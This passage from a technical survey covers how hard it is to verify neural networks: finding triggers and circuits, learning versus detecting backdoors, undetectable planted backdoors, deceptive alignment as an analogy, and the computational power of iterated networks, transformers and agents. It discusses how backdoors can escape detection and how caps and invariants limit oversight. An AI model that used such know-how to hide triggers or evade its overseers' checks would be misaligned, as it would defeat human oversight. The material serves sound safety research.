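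An ordinary robustness verifier can determine whether one particular filling of the patch is a trigger, but a patch of 64 black-or-white pixels has 2⁶⁴ fillings. An auditor looking for triggers could try to avoid checking them all by using the previous answers to choose each new check. Wurm showed that if a polynomial number of such checks were always enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Each higher level of this hierarchy allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every", and a collapse would mean that beyond some level the extra switches no longer make problems harder. Most theorists expect that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP because P = NP would also collapse it.

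The theorem matters only when patches can be large. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has 512 possible fillings, so 512 runs of a verifier can determine whether any of them is a trigger, though each run may be slow. Wurm's definition also ignores how a trigger arose, so it can count a patch large enough to show a whole cat, which may force the answer "cat" even in a good classifier. It also excludes triggers that work on most inputs but not all, which would be enough for many attackers.

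Practical detectors such as Neural Cleanse also search for triggers, but gradient-based methods let the patch take any real value, which Wurm showed changes the problem. The formula (u OR NOT u OR u) is true whether u is true or false, so no patch of 0s and 1s can bring M below ½. But setting u to ½ makes both of its signals 0, and M drops to 0. A search over real numbers would therefore report a trigger that no permitted patch can produce. Wurm suggests that this may help explain why such detectors find "triggers" that nobody planted. No one knows whether the real-valued version is as hard as the original.

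### Finding the part responsible for a behaviour

Inspectors can also ask which part of a network produces a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain networks through their internal computations, call such a part a circuit. This section uses "subnetwork" instead, to avoid confusion with Boolean circuits. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) made the field's informal questions precise and worked out how hard they are to answer for ordinary layered networks. The table shows the main questions. Removing a unit means setting its output to 0.

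| Query | Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subnetwork | Do some k units or fewer give the same output when all others are removed? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Ablation | Does removing some k units or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Can copying the values of k units or fewer from another input's run bring about that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
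| Necessary units | Do some k units or fewer include at least one from every sufficient subnetwork? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness | Can one remove any k units from a given set without changing the output? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Breaking point | Which subnetwork is sufficient but fails without one particular unit? | Polynomial time | Open |
| Concept units | Which units respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Polynomial time | Open |

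Checking one subnetwork on a single input takes just one forward pass, but the number of subnetworks makes the problem hard. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that a subnetwork with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, and one with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰. If the subnetwork must match the whole network on every input, each candidate also needs a verification proof, which moves the problem up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

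Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between given inputs and all inputs partly explains interpretability illusions, in which a subnetwork reproduces the network's behaviour on test inputs but not elsewhere. The gap also matters for hidden behaviour, because a subnetwork that fully explains the observed outputs may leave out the units that an unknown trigger would activate.

The search can be hard even when the responsible part is small. A million units contain about 8 × 10²⁷ sets of five, far too many to try. A better algorithm would confine the exponential growth to the number of units sought, taking something like 2⁵ × 1,000,000 steps. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for the first five queries in the table, even if the network's depth, number of outputs and largest weight are also small. Their proof assumes FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption about problems with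 small parameters. The exponential-time hypothesis implies this assumption, but because the hypothesis is false, it no longer gives a reason to believe the assumption, which may still be true.

Approximation doesn't help much either. Unless standard conjectures fail, no polynomial-time algorithm for the first four queries can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or let the user make the percentage error as small as they like. Randomised algorithms, and algorithms that may fail on a small share of networks, have similar limits.

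The easy queries require less. To find concept units, one runs the network on each input and reads off the units' values. To find a breaking point, one removes the units one by one in some fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one presumably doesn't, so at some point removing a unit makes the output wrong. Binary search finds such a unit in about 20 forward passes for a million units, although the subnetwork left at that point may still contain nearly the whole network. Checking robustness is also manageable if the given set is small, since 20 units have only about a million subsets.

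*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example of how removing units one at a time can miss the smallest set of units that gives the correct output. Six units compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", and the network combines all six with ⊕. The result is x₂, so the first unit is sufficient by itself. The first three units together are also sufficient, but removing any one of them gives a wrong output. A search that reaches these three therefore stops, although it could remove the second and third together.

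Hadad and colleagues also used α,β-CROWN on small image classifiers to find subnetworks whose output provably stays close to the full network's for every small change to the chosen images. The usual method, which checks only sample inputs, found subnetworks of similar size, but only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of them had this guarantee, depending on the dataset. The proofs made the search roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times slower. On one set of small photographs, it took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

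Adolfi and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop trying to interpret networks. NP-complete queries can be translated into formulas for SAT solvers, which often work well in practice. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the hard queries easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

### What training can produce

The theorems on triggers and subnetworks leave open whether any efficient method works on most networks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, that under standard cryptographic assumptions there are networks with planted behaviour that no efficient test can detect. One objection is that all these results concern either the worst case or networks built to deceive. Most networks get their weights from gradient training, which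 repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error on examples, and this process can't find everything that a network can express.

The standard example is parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a set are 1. The two-unit network from the first section computes it for two bits, and one hidden layer of k ReLU units can compute it for k bits. Suppose the training examples are random 64-bit inputs, each labelled with the parity of the same secret subset of bits. A network that computes the parity of all but one of the right bits matches the labels half the time, no more often than random guessing. Gradient training depends on small improvements, and including only some of the right bits doesn't produce any.

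The secret subset is easy to find by other means. Each example gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving such equations, recovers the subset from slightly more than 64 examples. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even gradient training can learn parities if the network is deliberately designed to make training carry out Gaussian elimination.

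General claims about what gradient training can't find are less certain than the parity example suggests. Many of them rest on the theory of statistical queries, which covers algorithms that see only noisy averages over the data. According to *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026), no theorem guarantees that these algorithms' limits also apply to gradient training. In one problem with d-dimensional inputs, the theory predicts that the number of examples needed grows polynomially with d, but gradient training needs only about log d examples.

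Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on this theory. It applies to attackers who plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with the response they want. The trained network's response shows whether an input counts as a trigger, so the training procedure must have learned the rule that defines triggers from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and get an equally accurate classifier of triggers. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no attacker can efficiently plant a backdoor that uses that rule in this way.

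Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed response whenever an input list of 16 numbers satisfied a secret rule. One rule depended on a single position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides' models were about 50 per cent accurate on new lists, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

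The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which the defender lacks if nobody has noticed the behaviour. Existing tools can sometimes supply these examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and Kaneko used the tool Piccolo to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about three times as many examples as with correct labels. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only what a network learns through the labels, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can alter the weights directly.

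### Learnability and detection

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) considered attackers who may choose the altered function freely. They defined a game in which the attacker first picks a function f from some class and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker picks a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

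The defender can read the function's full description and only has to judge the input she is given, so she doesn't need to find the trigger in advance. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look alike.

The defender, if she has unlimited computing time, can use learning to test whether a suspect input is a trigger. She draws a sample of inputs, small enough that it probably misses all the altered ones, and uses the function's outputs on that sample to predict its output on the suspect input. If she repeats this many times and most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the suspect input is probably a trigger.

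How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. For classifiers that output 1 above some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because a single input can get either label but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two inputs and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. In their proof, the chance of losing is at most about 15dε. For a trigger that affects one input in 2⁶⁴, this is below one in a million even if d is a trillion. Random testing would almost certainly miss such a trigger, but its rarity helps a defender who sees it when it arrives.

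The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any of its functions to any desired accuracy from random examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, at least when functions may consult a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues described one that no efficient algorithm can learn. It is defendable because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f to use.

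Decision trees show that defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If the inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reach any given leaf at depth k. Suppose f and f* have at most 1,000 leaves each and differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁴. All inputs that reach the same two leaves as the trigger get different outputs from f and f*, so the depths of those leaves add up to at least 64. A random trigger reaches a leaf of f at depth 32 or more with probability at most 1,000/2³², or about one in four million. The leaf of f* is therefore almost certainly deeper than 32, so the defender can flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 32 or more, without learning anything.

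The relation between learning and defence does not help with polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on this class, assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist, including a strong form of obfuscation. Since rounded networks can reproduce any such circuit, the result also applies to fixed-size networks. Shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, are not efficiently learnable under a standard cryptographic assumption, but whether they are efficiently defendable is an open question.

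A defender who can't detect planted behaviour may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed how to do this for restricted classes of functions, such as those that are close to linear. The defender queries the suspect function and uses the answers to compute clean outputs, without determining whether anyone tampered with the function.

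Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns by itself to cooperate only when it detects signs of training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing makes the trigger random in deceptive alignment, and a defence based on learning might reproduce the problem that learning caused. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of circuit used in their impossibility proof, but find it more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense. The developers of a real system also have its training data and a record of the training, which the defender in the game lacks, and this extra information might be enough to find the trigger.

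## Whether deployed systems are bounded

Most of the results so far concern a single forward pass, but people rarely run a network just once. A language model runs one pass for every token it writes. When a network steers a car, each command changes the car's position, which becomes part of the next input. An agent is a language model that a program calls in a loop to carry out a task, and it may also save notes to a file or use tools such as a Python interpreter. Unless something limits the number of passes, the argument that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to networks no longer holds.

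### One small network that can run any program

Even a tiny network can compute anything a program can if its output is repeatedly fed back as input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. Each network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four such numbers, which become the next input. They proved that every Turing machine can be simulated exactly by a network of this kind, with the number of iterations proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. Because a universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, a single fixed network can run any program stored in its four starting numbers.

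The network stores the tape as two numbers. The first holds the cells to the left of the head, starting with the nearest. The second holds the machine's current state, followed by the cells from the head onwards. The network encodes a 0 in a cell as the base-4 digit 1, and a 1 as the digit 3. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* used the same two digits for truth assignments, because the gap between them lets a continuous function extract the first digit.

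Leaving the state aside, suppose the cells from the head onwards are 1, 0, 1 and the only cell to the left is 0. The right half of the tape is coded as 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64 and the left half as 1/4. Suppose the machine replaces the 1 under its head with a 0 and moves right. The network multiplies 55/64 by 4 and subtracts the digit 3, which leaves 7/16, the code for 0, 1. It adds 1, the digit for the newly written 0, to the left half and divides by 4, which gives 5/16, the code for 0, 0. A real tape has no end, so its code has infinitely many digits. A half-tape of all 0s is coded as 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3.

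The third number is scratch space for these calculations, and the network uses the fourth to check that the starting numbers represent a tape. The check is necessary because verification covers every point in a region, such as every value of the first number between 0 and 1. Almost all of those values have a 0 or a 2 among their base-4 digits and so represent no tape. The network might reach the target set from such a point even though the machine it simulates never halts. An extra layer can't solve this by first turning every point into a valid tape. The layer computes a continuous function and the valid codes have gaps between them, so it would have to turn every point into the same tape.

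The network instead checks the digits as they come up. Before each step, it computes an error that is zero if the leading digit of each half is 1 or 3 and the state is valid. The fourth number stores the largest error so far. If the first number starts at 1/8, which is 0.02 in base 4, the error is ½, so the fourth number rises to ½ and never falls. The target set requires it to be 0, so this starting point can't reach the target. If the first number starts at 1/3 and the second is also valid, the error stays at zero. The network doesn't check digits that the head never reaches, but those digits don't affect the run.

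This construction needs exact arithmetic. Each shift of the tape multiplies a number, and any error in it, by 4, so 100 shifts magnify an error about 10⁶⁰ times. If each of the four numbers had 16 bits, the network would have only 2⁶⁴ possible states and would have to repeat one within 2⁶⁴ iterations. Deciding whether a rounded network of any width ever produces a given output is like the problem about circuits with feedback in the first section. It is in PSPACE and therefore decidable, but intractable in the worst case if P ≠ PSPACE. Bournez and colleagues also expect the problem to be easier for networks that can't magnify differences between inputs, a restriction that some designs already impose, but they haven't proved it.

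### Step limits

An engineer may want to know whether an iterated network can reach an unsafe set within some number of iterations. Bournez and colleagues showed that, for networks of width 4, the difficulty of this question depends on the number of iterations allowed and on how that number is written. The table compares their results with those for the same questions about general-purpose programs.

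| Limit on steps | Can the network reach the target from some allowed start? | Does the program accept some input? | Does the program accept one given input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, so the way a limit on the number of runs is written matters. In unary, a limit of 1,000,000 is a row of a million marks, which makes the input so long that running the network a million times counts as fast. In binary, the same limit takes only 20 digits, and another 20 digits would raise it to about a trillion. Running the network up to a limit written in binary can therefore take time exponential in the length of the input.

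The engineer's limit is the same number whether it is written in unary or binary. The unary row is the better guide if she can run the system all the way to the limit, because the remaining difficulty is finding the right starting point. The binary row applies to limits that take few digits to write but are too large to reach. For example, a limit with 60 binary digits can exceed 10¹⁸, and 10¹⁸ iterations would take about 32 years at a billion per second.

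The NP-complete problems are intractable only if P ≠ NP. The problems in the binary row have no polynomial-time algorithm regardless, because P is provably smaller than EXP and NEXP. The undecidability results don't depend on P ≠ NP either.

For programs, the NP-completeness proof uses a short program that reads an assignment of truth values and accepts if the assignment satisfies a given formula. The program accepts some input within the limit if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The NEXP-completeness proof uses formulas too large to write out. A small circuit describes each formula, and the program uses the circuit to generate and check the clauses one at a time.

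Programs and iterated networks are equally hard to analyse when they have the same step limit. The simulation turns any program into a network with only a constant factor more steps, and a program can run a network by putting its forward pass in a loop. A single pass is easier to analyse than an arbitrary program because it has a step limit, and giving a program the same limit makes it easier to analyse to the same degree.

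Bournez and colleagues proved that even estimating the worst output to within any fixed error below ¼ is NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases. With two more units per layer, their NP-completeness result also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh, provided the question allows a small tolerance. The corresponding question for smooth functions with a binary limit is open.

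### Transformers and inputs of any length

Even a single pass can lead to undecidable questions if the input has no maximum length. Language models are transformers, networks that apply the same parameters to every position in a text of any length. For each position, a transformer's attention layer scores the other positions and averages their values, giving more weight to positions with higher scores. Real models use softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Theorists often use a simpler rule, hardmax, which divides all the weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

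One pass over n tokens takes on the order of n² score calculations, so it always stops. But without a limit on n, there are infinitely many inputs to check. The always-halting program in the second section, which simulates another program for n steps, has the same problem.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) showed that it is undecidable whether any input makes a given transformer output 1, for transformers that use hardmax, have access to each position's exact number and pass their attention scores through a small ReLU network. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits in the calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input length, which is about as many bits as it takes to number the positions. The proof uses a puzzle about arranging square tiles so that their edges match. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether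 a suitable arrangement exists, because successive rows of tiles can record successive steps of a Turing machine. The transformer's input lists an arrangement, and the transformer outputs 1 if the tiles fit.

If inputs have at most n tokens, the problem becomes decidable. It is NP-complete if n is written in unary and NEXP-complete if n is written in binary. The same results hold when the number of steps is limited.

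Another way to make the problem decidable is to fix the number of bits per number, as real hardware does. A b-bit number has only 2ᵇ values, so the signals that encode position must eventually repeat, and attention cannot distinguish all the positions in a very long text. Sälzer and colleagues compare the effect to a limit on input length. They prove that the problem is in NEXP if the position signals repeat regularly, as they do in common designs. If the designer may choose any position signals that fit the number format, the problem is still decidable but NEXP-hard, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm even if P = NP.

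### Small transformers that count very high

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, found an even harder case at fixed precision. In their model, each attention step picks the single position with the highest score, taking either the first or the last if several tie. The transformer receives no position numbers, but a layer can restrict attention to earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs. Neither problem therefore has a polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

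The problem is this hard because a small transformer can require an enormous input. Suppose it accepts only texts of the form

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

in which each block has a four-bit number, a letter and a # sign. At each #, attention picks the nearest earlier #, and a few ReLU units check that the number has gone up by one. The transformer also checks that the text starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, so every accepted text has 16 blocks and 96 symbols. Each extra bit adds only a little to the transformer but doubles the number of blocks.

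Each block can also describe one cell of a Turing machine's tape, with the block's number as the cell's address and the whole tape written out again after every step. To check a cell, the transformer must find the same cell one step earlier. Attention can do this because that cell is the most recent earlier block with the same number. With N address bits, the transformer can check a complete run on a tape of 2ᴺ cells, while its size grows only polynomially with N. If the machine uses the tape as a binary counter, the run has at least 2 to the power of 2ᴺ steps. For N = 10, the tape has 1,024 cells and the shortest accepted text describes more than 10³⁰⁸ steps.

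Translating the transformer into a simpler device doesn't make it easier to analyse. A finite automaton reads its input once and stores only its current state, one of a fixed list. Deciding whether an automaton accepts anything takes time polynomial in its size. But if an automaton accepts at least one text, it accepts one shorter than its number of states. An automaton equivalent to the transformer with N = 10 would therefore need more than 10³⁰⁸ states.

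The problem's complexity depends heavily on whether attention can find the most recent match. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that it drops to NEXP if every layer looks only at earlier positions and ties go to the first match instead of the last. Their hardness result is compatible with the NEXP bound of Sälzer and colleagues, which also holds at fixed precision, because the two results concern different types of attention. Hardmax and softmax divide the weight among tied positions, and with enough ties each share becomes too small for the number format. This doesn't happen when attention picks a single position. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether transformers with softmax and fixed precision can be as compact, so their hardness result doesn't yet cover the attention that language models use.

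| Transformer | Inputs | Does it accept any input? | Needs P ≠ NP to be intractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax, with exact or logarithmic precision | Any length | Undecidable | No |
| The same | At most n tokens, n in unary | NP-complete | Yes |
| The same | At most n tokens, n in binary | NEXP-complete | No |
| Fixed precision, any position signals | Any length | Decidable, NEXP-hard | No |
| Fixed precision, repeating position signals | Any length | In NEXP | No lower bound given |
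| One position per attention step, ties to the last match | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | No |

No real model can take in a text that describes 10³⁰⁸ steps. If inputs are limited to a million tokens, the counting construction proves much less. The problem is in NP when the length limit is written in unary.

### Whether transformers are Turing complete

Two recent theorems give seemingly opposite answers to whether transformers are Turing complete, that is, able to express any computation, but both can be true because they keep different things fixed. Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that transformers are Turing complete even with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that no single transformer with finite precision is Turing complete.

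Li and Wang simulate a Turing machine by using the context window, the stretch of recent text that the model can attend to, as a queue. To produce the next token, attention fetches the oldest token in the window and a small network applies the machine's rule to it. The new token joins the end of the queue and the oldest drops out, so the tape circulates through the window, one cell per token. A machine that uses s cells needs a window of about s tokens, and each of its steps may take about s tokens because the whole tape may have to go round. The weights never change, but the window must grow with the memory the computation needs, and the position signals must change with the window so that they still pick out the oldest token.

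Qiao and colleagues keep the position signals fixed as well. With finite precision, these signals start to repeat and small attention weights round to zero. Rounding limits how much of the text can affect the output, even if the transformer nominally attends to all of it. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but beyond some length the transformer can no longer give a different answer to each one.

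In *Position* (May 2026), Cui, Wei and He argue that this confusion runs through much of the literature. They distinguish a fixed system, in which one transformer handles inputs of every length, from a family of transformers whose context window or precision grows with the input. They place Li and Wang's result in the second group and compare such families to Boolean circuits. A family with one circuit for each input length can compute what a single circuit can't, but this doesn't make any one circuit Turing complete.

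*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) also lets the window grow. Its construction multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, so that softmax can still concentrate on a single position in a very long text. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) report in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that this construction needs exponentially many tokens and a precision that grows in proportion to the running time.

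Brösamle and Eckstein studied softmax transformers with rounded values that simulate a Turing machine up to a time limit chosen in advance. The width and depth of these transformers grow only logarithmically with the limit. Brösamle and Eckstein estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens. None of these transformers is Turing complete, but one of modest size can run any program for longer than would be practical. An analyst therefore gains little from knowing that a fixed transformer isn't Turing complete.

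### Context, memory and tools

Deployed models have a fixed context window and fixed precision, as Cui and colleagues point out, so what they can compute depends heavily on what happens when the window fills up. A separate program, the context manager, decides which tokens the model receives at each step. Cui and colleagues proved results for two simple kinds of context manager.

Some deployed systems replace old text with a summary written by the model. Apart from the input it hasn't read yet, such a system has a fixed amount of memory, so it is no more powerful than a finite automaton. For example, it can't check whether two texts are identical if their length is unlimited.

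The other kind keeps the full text in a queue outside the model. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens, and the manager deletes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. This system can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute with memory proportional to the length of its input, and a window of two tokens is enough. If the manager also lets the model read and write an unlimited external memory, the system becomes Turing complete.

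These results also determine which questions about the systems are decidable, as the table shows for a model that always picks its next token by a fixed rule.

| What surrounds the model | Computing power | Behaviour on one given input | Whether any input, of any length, leads to a given output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of old text | At most a finite automaton | Decidable | Decidable |
| A queue as long as the input | Memory proportional to the input | Decidable | Undecidable |
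| Unlimited external memory | Any Turing machine | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For any given input, the queue has a fixed length and therefore finitely many possible contents, so the system must eventually stop or repeat itself. The question about all inputs is still undecidable, because the system can check whether its input is a complete record of some Turing machine's run, from its start until it halts, using memory proportional to the record's length. Some input passes this check if and only if the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

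Qiao and colleagues proved that an agent with a growing memory can simulate any Turing machine even if its transformers have finite precision. The memory holds the machine's current configuration. In each cycle, one transformer decides whether to stop and another computes the machine's next step. Tools fetch the relevant part of the memory and write back the result. These tools run in linear time and don't depend on which machine the agent is simulating.

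Another experiment compared agents with single models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The agent computed one operation at a time and stored each result, while the single model had to give its answer in one response. On the longest expressions, the agents built on three language models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate. This suggests that external memory also helps in practice, but expressions of at most 30 operations can't show whether a system is Turing complete.

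Tools can make the system Turing complete even if the transformer does almost nothing. Cui and colleagues note that a context manager that can run Python programs is Turing complete by itself. Verifying an agent that writes and runs code therefore includes verifying whatever programs it might write, which is difficult even when every weight of the model is known.

### What a cap on tokens and time buys

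People who hold the bounded view can reply that no real system runs for ever. Operators can limit the number of tokens in a response, the number of tool calls and the total running time. If they enforce such limits on the whole system, including its tools, its behaviour becomes decidable.

A cap also makes failures easy to confirm. Someone who finds a prompt that leads to harmful behaviour can share it, along with any random numbers the model used and any replies from outside services, so that others can replay the run. This is why the problem with a unary limit is in NP.

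But a cap doesn't make verification tractable. Reachability is NP-complete even for a single pass, and each further pass makes the problem larger. The rounded network with a million weights in the first section takes very roughly 64 million gates, so unrolling it for a million passes gives a circuit of about 64 trillion gates. A cap also doesn't give networks an advantage over ordinary software, because a program with a timeout gets the same benefit and ordinary computers are finite too.

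A cap on tokens has to come with a limit on the tools' running time, because a model can write a loop in a few dozen tokens that keeps a Python interpreter running indefinitely. The number of tokens may not even measure the computation inside the model. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, studied transformers that apply the same layers several times before producing each token. In their construction, L rounds through the layers replace L ordinary tokens, so the text becomes shorter by a factor of L while the computation stays the same. The construction assumes that the right values are already in the model's memory, and the paper reports no experiments on trained models. Still, it shows that a cap on tokens limits computation only if the number of rounds per token is limited too.

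Memory that outlasts a session causes a similar problem. If an operator restarts an agent every morning with the notes it saved the day before, a daily cap limits each session but not the total computation across sessions. A proof that the agent is safe for one day, starting with no notes, doesn't cover the second day. Similarly, a proof for a cap of one million tokens doesn't cover the second million if the operator later raises the cap to two million.

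An analyst can sometimes do without a cap by proving an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. For example, the absolute-value network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) turns every number between −1 and 1 into a number between 0 and 1. If the first input is between −1 and 1 and each output becomes the next input, the values stay in that range however many times the network runs, so the analyst has to verify only one pass. For an agent, the condition would have to hold for every set of notes that one session could leave for the next.

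This method can't work for every safe system, because some safe iterated networks have no invariant that a program can check. If every safe network had one, one program could search through possible invariants while another searched for a run that reaches the unsafe set. One of the two searches would always succeed, which would make an undecidable problem decidable. An engineer can still try to design a network that has such an invariant.

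## Whether reading the weights reveals more than running the network

An analyst has to read a network's weights to prove an invariant, because running the network covers only the inputs she tries. Reading is clearly better for some networks. For example, the weights of a single ReLU unit can reveal the one input that triggers it, which random tests would almost certainly miss. It is much less clear whether the weights help a method that has to work for any network.

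Rice's theorem suggests that reading a general-purpose program's code reveals no more than running it. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to read the theorem. One is that nobody can do anything useful with a program except run it. The other is that the halting problem is the easiest non-trivial question about what programs compute. Theorists have looked for versions of both claims for Boolean circuits. Since rounded networks can be written as circuits and ReLU units can reproduce gates, the results apply to networks too.

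### Counting the accepted inputs

The most direct translation fails, because a single run settles some non-trivial input-output properties, such as "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0".

In *Looking for an Analogue of Rice's Theorem in Complexity Theory* (1996), Borchert and Stephan avoided such cases by considering only properties that depend on how many inputs make a circuit output 1. Examples are "outputs 1 on at least one input" and "outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs". They proved that every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as every problem in UP, the class of NP problems whose yes answers each have exactly one short proof. Most theorists believe that some UP problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

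The property "accepts at least 100 inputs" shows why such a result is plausible. Any UP problem can be written as the question of whether a circuit C, which accepts at most one input, accepts any. We can build a larger circuit with one extra input bit. When the extra bit is 0, the new circuit accepts exactly 99 fixed inputs, and when it is 1, the new circuit behaves like C. The new circuit therefore accepts 100 inputs if C accepts one, and 99 if C accepts none. For every non-trivial counting property, the answer changes between some number and the next, so the same construction works with that number in place of 99. According to Impagliazzo and colleagues, later work strengthened the result to NP-hardness.

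A network's exact failure rate is a count of this kind, divided by the number of possible inputs. Reading the weights therefore gives no fast general way to compute it, although running the network on random inputs can estimate it.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) conjectured in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that if a fast algorithm can answer a question about a circuit's behaviour from its code, another fast algorithm can answer it just by running the circuit. For example, it is easy to find a circuit's output when every input bit is 0, but reading the code doesn't help because one run is enough. They called the conjecture a scaled-down Rice's theorem, and theorists now call it the Black-Box Hypothesis.

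Let L be a set of circuits such that if two circuits compute the same function, L contains both or neither. Suppose a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide from a circuit's description whether the circuit is in L, with an error probability of at most 1/3. The hypothesis is that some randomised polynomial-time algorithm can then decide this correctly with probability above 2/3, given only the circuit's size and its outputs on inputs the algorithm chooses.

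A proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P ≠ NP. Suppose a circuit accepts either nothing or a single random input. Someone who can only run the circuit has to try a large share of its 2ⁿ inputs to find out which. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could decide this from the code, and the hypothesis would be false.

Reading the weights can be worthwhile even if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns algorithms that give a correct answer for every circuit, so it doesn't rule out methods that succeed on some networks and return no answer on others. For example, interval bounds may certify one network but fail to certify another that computes the same function. When such a method succeeds, its proof can cover far more inputs than anyone could run the network on.

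### Obfuscation

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its code is unintelligible. An ideal obfuscator would turn any circuit into a "virtual black box", whose code reveals only what one could learn just as efficiently by running it. If such an obfuscator existed, the Black-Box Hypothesis would follow, because an algorithm that decides an input-output property from a circuit's code must give the same answer for the obfuscated circuit, and another algorithm could compute that answer by running the circuit.

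Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. Their argument is simplest for programs that accept inputs of any length. It uses two long secret strings, α and β. Program C outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input. Program D takes another program as its input and outputs 1 if that program, given α, returns β within some time limit. Anyone who has the code of C, however garbled, can feed it to D and get a 1. Someone who can only run C and D can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0 without guessing the secrets.

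A circuit takes inputs of fixed length, so the garbled code of C might be too long for D to take as input. Barak and colleagues solved this with encryption. Their version of D outputs α in encrypted form, one bit at a time. It also takes two encrypted bits, applies a gate to them and returns the encrypted result. Someone with the code of C can use D to run C gate by gate on the encrypted α, then give D the resulting encrypted β to obtain the secret. The encryption exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

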